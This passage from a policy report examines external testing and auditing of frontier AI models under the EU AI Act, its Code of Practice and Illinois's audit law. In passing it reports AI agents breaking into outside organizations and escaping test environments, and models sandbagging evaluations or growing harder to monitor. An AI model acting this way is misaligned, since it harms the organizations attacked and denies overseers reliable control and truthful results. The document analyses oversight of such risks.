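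CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. Meta declined to sign the final Code, saying that it restricted innovation and that some of its measures went beyond the AI Act. Meta's legal argument has some merit on outside testing, because the Act allows a developer to do all its testing internally. Supporters of the rule can answer that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that leading developers were already using outside testers. A company that disagrees can decline to sign the Code.

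There is also the practical objection that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Its members benefit if regulators believe this, but the shortage is plausible, and it explains why the Code excuses a developer whose search for evaluators fails. But the developer runs the search, and it is more likely to find nobody if it sets strict security conditions and gives evaluators little notice.

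### What "adequate access" could mean

"Adequate" access could mean a few days with a chat window, or two months with direct access to the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

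| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | System prompt, list of safeguards, broad outline of training data and internal tests | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probability of each word it might produce | Also detailed test methods and settings | State of the art |
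| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Also full test reports, transcripts and details of the datasets | More innovative |

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator with AL2 access can see that probability directly. By the rule of thumb from the discussion of system cards, an evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer to rule out a chance that high. With AL2 access, training the model further can also show whether it is able to do a task it refuses. The paper suggests that AL3, which gives still more access, could help reveal models that deliberately underperform.

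Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design, and might leak ways to get past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's permissions and signing confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly achievable today, but had found no case of outsiders getting AL3 access to a closed model.

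The levels are less useful for deciding how long evaluators should have. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving evaluators minimal time, yet they list at least 20 business days for both AL1 and AL2. They also treat this figure as a requirement of the Code, although the Code gives it only as an example. They acknowledge that people could interpret the Code differently.

### What evaluators have actually received

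In 2025, several developers gave outsiders less than AL1. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers on one model each, using their disclosures or survey answers. The table shows four of the eight, and Anthropic's access time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access to the model |
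|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Version without safety training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Standard model with filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Version without safety training |

Twenty business days is four weeks, so Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators too little time. The model version that Google DeepMind provided did not meet the other condition. xAI reported meeting both conditions but did not name its evaluators. The figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are the most that any outside evaluator got, so a typical evaluator may have had less. The entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

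To be independent, outside evaluators need control over how their findings are reported as well as access to the model. OpenAI had the final say on which parts of the outside evaluators' reports went into its system card, although METR published its own report in full. At Google DeepMind, internal experts rated the severity of the outside evaluators' findings and wrote the reports. The Future of Life Institute published this information nine months before the Commission could enforce the Act, so it cannot show how developers behave when they risk a fine.

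### How the Model Report can guide a test

An evaluator with a few weeks cannot test everything, and a good Model Report would help her choose what to test. Suppose the report concludes that a model's biological risk is acceptable, and the model completed 2 of 100 laboratory tasks with safeguards and 64 without them. The whole justification depends on the safeguards, so she should spend her time attacking them. If the model had completed only 3 tasks without safeguards, the justification would depend on its lack of skill, and she should instead give it better tools, further training and more attempts. A public summary that gave only the result with safeguards would look the same in both cases.

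Evaluators can use other parts of the report to choose what to test. If the developer writes that its justification would fail once the model could search the scientific literature, an evaluator can connect the model to a literature database and check whether the justification still holds. The description of elicitation shows which methods nobody tried. A claim that the model is similarly safe identifies a risk that outsiders may never have examined. The AI Office can ask for more sample outputs if the first five look odd.

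The report is less helpful for finding threats that the developer never considered. The Code requires some open-ended testing for this reason, but the developer decides how much. Martino Lena argues that the decision about when to stop testing is part of a model's safety case, and that developers do not have to disclose it as a decision. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible. The Code already covers part of this by requiring developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but they do not have to explain in the Model Report why the testers stopped after 60 attempts and not 600.

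The evaluator may also never see the report. It goes to the AI Office, often after the outside tests are over, and the Code entitles the evaluator to only some of the underlying information, such as earlier test results. The AI Office is therefore best placed to use the report, either for its own tests or to question the developer.

Reviewing Model Reports takes skilled staff. The experts who chaired the drafting said they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the category of models covered, the AI Office could receive far more Model Reports than its specialists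 can read closely.

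## The European Commission's evaluation powers and first information requests

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information beyond what developers choose to put in their Model Reports, test models itself and order changes. In May, when the Office could only ask, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and request access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that from August access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary.

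### Documents first, then tests

Three articles of the AI Act set out the AI Office's powers, in rough order of severity. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as graduated.

| Article | Power | When the AI Office can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer complies with the Act |
| 92 | Test the model, directly or through independent experts | When the Article 91 information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks |
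| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds noncompliance or a serious systemic risk |

Article 101 allows fines at every stage, including for misleading answers and refusing access to a model. Christoph estimates that the 3% maximum would exceed €9 billion for a company as large as Alphabet.

In practice, an even milder step comes before the formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. In these dialogues, officials discuss a developer's practices with the developer. They may use the formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

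When officials check whether a developer is complying, Article 92 makes documents the normal evidence and testing the exception. But the documents that most need checking with a test may not look deficient. If a developer accurately reports a weak evaluation of its model's hacking ability, it could argue that the information is sufficient because nothing is missing. Officials could answer that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that they cannot judge whether the developer met that standard without trying a stronger method. The officials' reading seems better, since Article 92 refers to information that is insufficient "to assess compliance", but no court has ruled on it.

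The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate systemic-risk models to investigate those risks, without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, and documents cannot replace that evaluation. So the EU's lawmakers put disclosure first but did not treat it as a substitute for testing.

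Documents still help the Commission's officials prepare to test a model. A request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and officials who know little about the model will struggle to write a convincing one. Before requesting access, the Commission's officials can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

For now, the Commission can do little about models from before August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring these models into compliance. The Code lets developers use some of them as a safety reference to skip outside testing of a new model.

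### Who can tell officials that a document is wrong

Officials may need outside experts to tell them when to doubt a reassuring report. The Act gives this role partly to the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk if a simple majority of its members support it and it includes relevant facts and a justification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Article 92 gives such an alert as its main example of a reason to investigate, though the AI Office can also act without one. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's short account of the meeting does not mention an alert.

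The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes three channels that the AI Office has opened for people outside it. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to report a provider of an AI system that the office supervises. People who work with developers can use the Whistleblower Tool to report possible violations securely. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can use the third channel to complain if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules. 高 explains that these complaints can concern poor documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.

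The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for safety testing. An engineer may know that her team ran a dangerous-capability test five times and reported the lowest result, which no customer could discover. Customers also depend on the company they would be reporting. The Future of Life Institute's Risto Uuk warned in April that a developer might retaliate against a complainant with worse access or higher prices. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), he asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default. The Commission says it will keep information from all three channels confidential.

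### How deep an evaluation can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that let software send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, settles much of what that phrase covers, which a developer could otherwise have spent months disputing. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

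On paper, this access goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Uuk illustrates what shallower access can miss with METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing.

Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who only want to check a benchmark score could not easily justify asking for the weights. Developers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Uuk wanted the regulation to state that evaluators could test versions without safety measures. The final text does not mention such versions, but a filter that blocks every biology question would clearly impede a biology test. Employees at many developers can already use the model without such a filter.

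The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. If a developer could read the test questions, it could train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying problem. Switching off the logs protects the test better than the Code's ban on storing evaluators' inputs, which a signatory could break unnoticed. But it also weakens security, because developers use access logs to notice when someone is copying their weights. They could reasonably ask the Commission to leave those logs on.

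The regulation does not set a minimum length for evaluations. The Commission decides the time limit in each case, so it can give itself two months where a company might have given an outside tester one week. The chapter on evaluations also does not require the findings to be published. Uuk had recommended public summaries with trade secrets removed. Without them, the public could learn that the AI Office had tested a model without learning whether it passed.

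### Independence and the 12-month look-back

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, by a procurement procedure or directly from the Scientific Panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether she shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider her contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, including providers whose models she would not test. Experts must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment.

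These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. European regulators in older fields are stricter. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five years. He also objected that the draft ignored ties such as research funding and access to computing power. The final version added the duty to declare interests, but its list of factors is still short.

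Some leniency is reasonable because the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually worked with the companies that make them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, for example, sits on the Scientific Panel and co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in under terms agreed with OpenAI. If the Commission wanted Wijk to evaluate an OpenAI model next spring, it would have to consider that relationship, and under a strict 12-month ban it would have to find someone else. Uuk himself proposed letting people move straight from industry into evaluation until August 2028, and after that excluding anyone who had a conflict in the previous 12 months. He also wanted to bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after an evaluation, since someone hoping for a job might write a gentler report.

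### Acting before the investigation is over

A full investigation could take longer than a model stays on sale. The regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the law.

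Under the second condition, the Commission could not use this power against a developer that did everything the Act requires, even if its model turned out to be dangerous. It could still evaluate the model and then order mitigation under Article 93. Uuk also saw no reason for the draft to confine interim measures to the period before proceedings open, and he wanted it to state explicitly that they cover models already on sale. The Commission changed neither point, although the word "including" leaves room for measures against models on sale.

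The Commission can ask questions or test a model without first opening formal proceedings. It imposes fines through those proceedings. If it reaches preliminary findings against a developer, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

### The requests of August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the documents were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

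News reports differ on which companies had to answer which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models, but gives no figures by topic. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, describes two sets of requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety practices, while more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Mätzler's account fits Euractiv's better, because he writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Probably far fewer than 30 companies, therefore, had to answer the safety questions.

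Virkkunen did not name the companies. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers with which it had been in close contact for months. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

The safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. These last two questions are well suited to a document request because a developer can state exactly which version of the model an evaluator received, for how long and with which tools. Officials can then compare the answer with the Code's rule on outside evaluators and ask the evaluator to confirm it.

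Recommendations are harder to follow up through documents alone. Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets past a model's biological safeguards, and recommends a new filter. The developer replies that it added one in June. Officials could confirm the date from the company's records, but someone would have to try the jailbreak again, along with a few variations, to learn whether the filter works.

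A company that ignores a request will get a second one, Euractiv reports, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

### No announced evaluation so far

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. Its strongest publicly known action concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organizations during tests. According to a report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called the cases the first test of the new rules.

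In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

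More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, the AI Office was still working from documents. This is partly defensible, because officials need transcripts, alerts and internal messages to find out what happened in July, and they can demand these under Article 91. Testing a model would not show who decided to let the hacking test continue. But it could answer the more urgent questions of whether OpenAI's current models would still try to break out if hundreds of them worked together, and whether the new safeguards would stop them.

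The Commission may not have the authority to pursue the incidents. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the AI Act's exemption for research covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol because that model was already on the market.

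### How many people there are to do this

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier said the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

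Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams together have 72 people and would have 110 if they got every proposed post, still 50 short of that minimum. The gap is larger because the AI Office must also enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its labeling rules for many products.

By a rough calculation, the safety team could test about eight models a year. This assumes that four specialists need six weeks to test one model for one of the Code's four main risks, so testing for all four takes 96 person-weeks. It also assumes that half of the 38 staff do nothing else for 44 weeks a year, which gives 836 person-weeks. Anthropic alone published system cards for new models in June, twice in September and again in November. The AI Office could therefore carry out a handful of serious evaluations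 a year, but it could not check every release, even if its real capacity were twice this estimate.

Outside experts could add to the AI Office's capacity to evaluate models. In July, the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation. But most of the Scientific Panel's members have academic jobs, and Christoph thinks the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but not neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of them yet.

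### Paperwork or enforcement

Christoph worried in May that the new regime might produce "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement" and no safety information anyone could act on. The first four months are consistent with that worry, but also with a regulator using its powers in order. He had suggested that the AI Office send early requests to all the Code's signatories, to find gaps before they became normal practice. The AI Office started soon, but sent fewer safety requests than he had suggested.

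The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which the Commission also enforces itself. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still mattered, because companies that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously after seeing officials ask detailed questions.

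If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as fast as it did under the platform law. That law is a weaker guide to whether the Commission will test a model. The early case against X concerned content moderation, transparency reports and deceptive design, and officials could see much of the evidence by using the site, which would not work for a hidden dangerous capability. The Commission also had more staff to enforce the platform law, with years of experience in competition cases.

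Political pressure may slow it further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Touzet's organization and others urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, and she told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". A second open letter, which Uuk summarizes in his November newsletter, asks the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories note that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

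The Commission could also settle under Article 93, which lets a developer offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk and lets the Commission make them binding and drop the matter. OpenAI might promise, for instance, that a monitor will stop any agent that tries to leave its test environment. Making that promise binding could improve safety sooner than years of litigation over the research exemption. The Commission can reopen a case if a developer breaks its commitments, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and OpenAI's monitoring reports alone would not show which escapes the monitor had missed.

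## Mandatory audits: the proposal for graded assurance and the Illinois and California laws

The European Union relies on a public agency to check what developers report. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors do most of this work under government supervision. In July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, and in September California passed two laws about who may audit AI. None of these state laws expressly requires anyone to test a model.

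### The argument for auditing

Brundage and colleagues start from the premise that developers have good reasons to keep some safety details confidential. They think companies could publish more than they do, but expect public information to become less useful as systems grow more complex. When several models work on a task together, for example, people may learn little from the final answer about how the models produced it or where they might fail.

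The second premise is that interpreting the evidence takes expertise. A hospital choosing an AI assistant could learn little from 5,000 pages of transcripts from a hacking test, even if it were allowed to read them. One audit could serve thousands of customers who would otherwise each have to investigate the developer, much as one set of audited accounts serves all of a company's investors.

The third premise is that companies have a poor record of checking themselves. The paper's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to Boeing's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. AI developers face similar pressure when a safety team's doubts could delay a launch.

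Brundage and colleagues conclude that someone independent should examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The first two premises support this fairly well. The third, about history, is less straightforward, because Enron and Wirecard, which they also discuss, both had outside auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. The historical record therefore supports outside checks only when the auditor has enough access and independence. The argument also depends on audits of frontier developers finding enough problems to justify their cost. There is little evidence on this yet, since Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing of the kind they describe did not exist at the end of 2025.

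The proposal favors private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep technical experts, and because private auditing would prevent one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. The AI Office's 38-person safety team suggests that the hiring problem is real, but private firms would have to recruit from the same small pool. Governments would still set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Without this oversight, according to the proposal, audits could become "compliance theater".

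The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal safety work, and so do Brundage and colleagues. Calling it a complement doesn't settle who decides what the outsider examines. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope of an audit if they find something worrying. An outsider who could only repeat the developer's chosen tests would have trouble finding what those tests missed.

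### Lessons from finance and aviation

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can review a company's most sensitive records without publishing them. The paper attributes failures such as Enron to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. After Enron, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

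Finance also has an "expectations gap". Much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that. The paper therefore recommends that every AI audit state how much confidence it provides and what it did not cover.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. For AI, this means auditing the whole company, not just its best-known model. A developer may control its flagship chatbot well but also have a riskier model that only employees use. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed.

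Even an accurate audit can soon become outdated, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to specify the model version and settings it covers, and to expire when either changes materially. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, examining major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring a model's behavior continuously.

### Four levels of assurance

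The word "audit" could mean three weeks of testing or permanent inspectors in a data center, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These rank how much confidence an audit provides in its conclusions, including conclusions about the company as a whole. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 instead rank access to a model.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
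|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper three levels assumed substantial investment, and the authors call their cost estimates very uncertain.

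At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They query several versions of it, with and without its safety filters, run their own private tests and read a limited set of internal documents. They might report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and they could miss an ability that takes more effort to elicit. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

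At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of the training and testing logs, read records of the company's decisions, interview staff in several departments and can remove all of the model's safeguards. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they were given is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release procedure. They should be able to catch a developer that published only the lowest result from five test runs, but could still miss a hidden system or a sophisticated fraud.

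AAL-3 gives auditors full access to every model, including its weights, and the authority to examine anything in the company. They watch major decisions as managers make them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, so they can conclude that there has been no secret training run above an agreed size. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. A very determined cheat could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

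AAL-4 audits are for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. The teams might establish whether a developer had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even if it had tried to evade them. The proposal compares this level to the verification of arms-control treaties, and suggests that the US and China might one day need such audits to trust each other's promises.

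For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Cost is a weak objection for large developers, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold that California and Illinois use. The cost estimates may be low, though, because the computing credits alone for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost as much as the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

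### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's mandatory yearly audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Most of the rest of SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53, including the computing power and revenue thresholds that define a large frontier developer.

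The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Every year, each large developer must hire an independent outside auditor to check its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section in question is Section 10, under which a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework
- publish a transparency report with each new model
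- send the state summaries of risks from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

The audit is therefore narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

In a signed report, the lead auditor must certify whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations and recommend how to improve compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people with enough power to implement them. This last part could be revealing, since an auditor of OpenAI might have asked who could stop the hacking test on June 27 and why on-call staff advised against it.

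The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

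The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost no compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until 2029.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the Senate-passed version published by the Illinois General Assembly, failing to have an audit can lead to a fine.

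### Whether the audit tests the model

The audit provision does not mention testing a model. The auditor has a right to access "materials", which most naturally means documents and records. She could argue that she needs to use the model to check a claim about it, such as the claim that a promised filter is running. If the developer refused, a court might have to decide.

Illinois therefore requires auditors to verify compliance and evaluate the developer's internal controls, but not to evaluate the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the new element as independent verification. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", which could easily create an expectations gap before the first audit by giving readers the impression that someone will test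 the models.

The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into one AAL level. Its governance review resembles AAL-2, because the auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses how the company makes decisions. Its examination of the model may fall short of even AAL-1, where auditors run their own tests. An Illinois auditor has to establish only that the company followed its release procedure, while an AAL-2 auditor might also report that she reproduced the company's tests.

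For example, a developer might promise in its framework to have each new model attempt 20 simulated attacks on company networks before release, with a limit of two hours per attack. If the model succeeds in more than five, the developer must install a monitor that can stop an attack in progress. The new model succeeds in three. The developer releases it without the monitor and publishes both the result and the time limit.

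Some months later, the auditor reads the logs. She confirms that the testers ran all 20 attacks for two hours each and counted the successes correctly. The executive named in the framework also approved the release. The auditor correctly reports that the developer complied. But real attackers can take longer than two hours, and with two days per attack the model would have succeeded in 12 of the 20. Nobody learns this, because the framework did not promise a longer test and the act does not require one.

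An auditor running her own tests might have found the problem at AAL-1, and would have had a better chance at AAL-2, with more time and deeper access. The Illinois auditor could mention the two-hour limit in her report, but the act calls for recommendations on compliance, not on whether the framework is good enough.

The Illinois audit would still catch failures that a reader of the system card could not. If the model had succeeded in seven attacks and the developer had released it without the monitor, the auditor would find a clear violation in the logs. If the developer had run all 20 attacks five times and published only the lowest score, the auditor could find the other four runs and ask whether the published figure was misleading.

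In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to state in a signed report whether the missing misalignment safeguards were a material deviation from OpenAI's framework. The report would have provided an outside judgment without a lawsuit, but perhaps a year after the release and from a firm that OpenAI had chosen and paid.

How much an auditor can demand depends heavily on the framework. If the developer in the example had promised to test its models as thoroughly as a capable attacker would, the auditor would have had to judge whether two hours was enough. Auditing can therefore strengthen the incentive, already present under SB 53, to promise less. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for auditors to apply. They mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private organizations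 decide how to meet it. Under such a limit, an auditor would probably need to test the model, because following a weak framework would no longer be enough.

The audit also covers incidents only in part, because the duty to report them is in Section 15, which is outside the audit. The auditor can check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its framework, but the act does not require her to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore not exempt developers from the Illinois audit.

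### Who can do the audits and who pays

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase is familiar from financial auditing, but frontier AI has no equivalent standards. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. The AI Evaluator Forum has written an early standard, AEF-1, which covers topics including independence and the disclosure of limits on access.

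Business groups raised this objection in California. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's auditor registry "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that it would lead to audits of questionable quality. Her objection is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, where good methods can become outdated within months. It applies less to an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its written procedures. Auditors do such checks routinely, though they reveal less about the model than capability tests do.

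Few people can do the harder kind of audit. Illinois lets a firm qualify if it has experience hiring or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could lead an audit and bring in specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect such teams and also propose training academics, including graduate students, to join them. However, many experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. The Illinois act prohibits financial interests between the developer and the "third party" it hires. It is unclear whether this covers a subcontractor's personal shares, although the audit report must list conflicts of interest for everyone involved.

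Auditors may also avoid the riskiest companies for fear of lawsuits. If a small firm's critical report caused a developer's share price to fall, the firm could face a claim many times larger than its fee. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, written so that people harmed by a model can still sue someone.

The auditor's financial dependence on the developer is harder to fix. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues considered a ban on result-based fees insufficient and wanted progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. If a specialist firm's only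 clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees, each would supply 20%.

The state could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a developer could not reward a lenient auditor. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering the act among large developers, which would give it a way to collect the money. However, state officials might choose auditors badly or spend too little.

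### Protecting secrets

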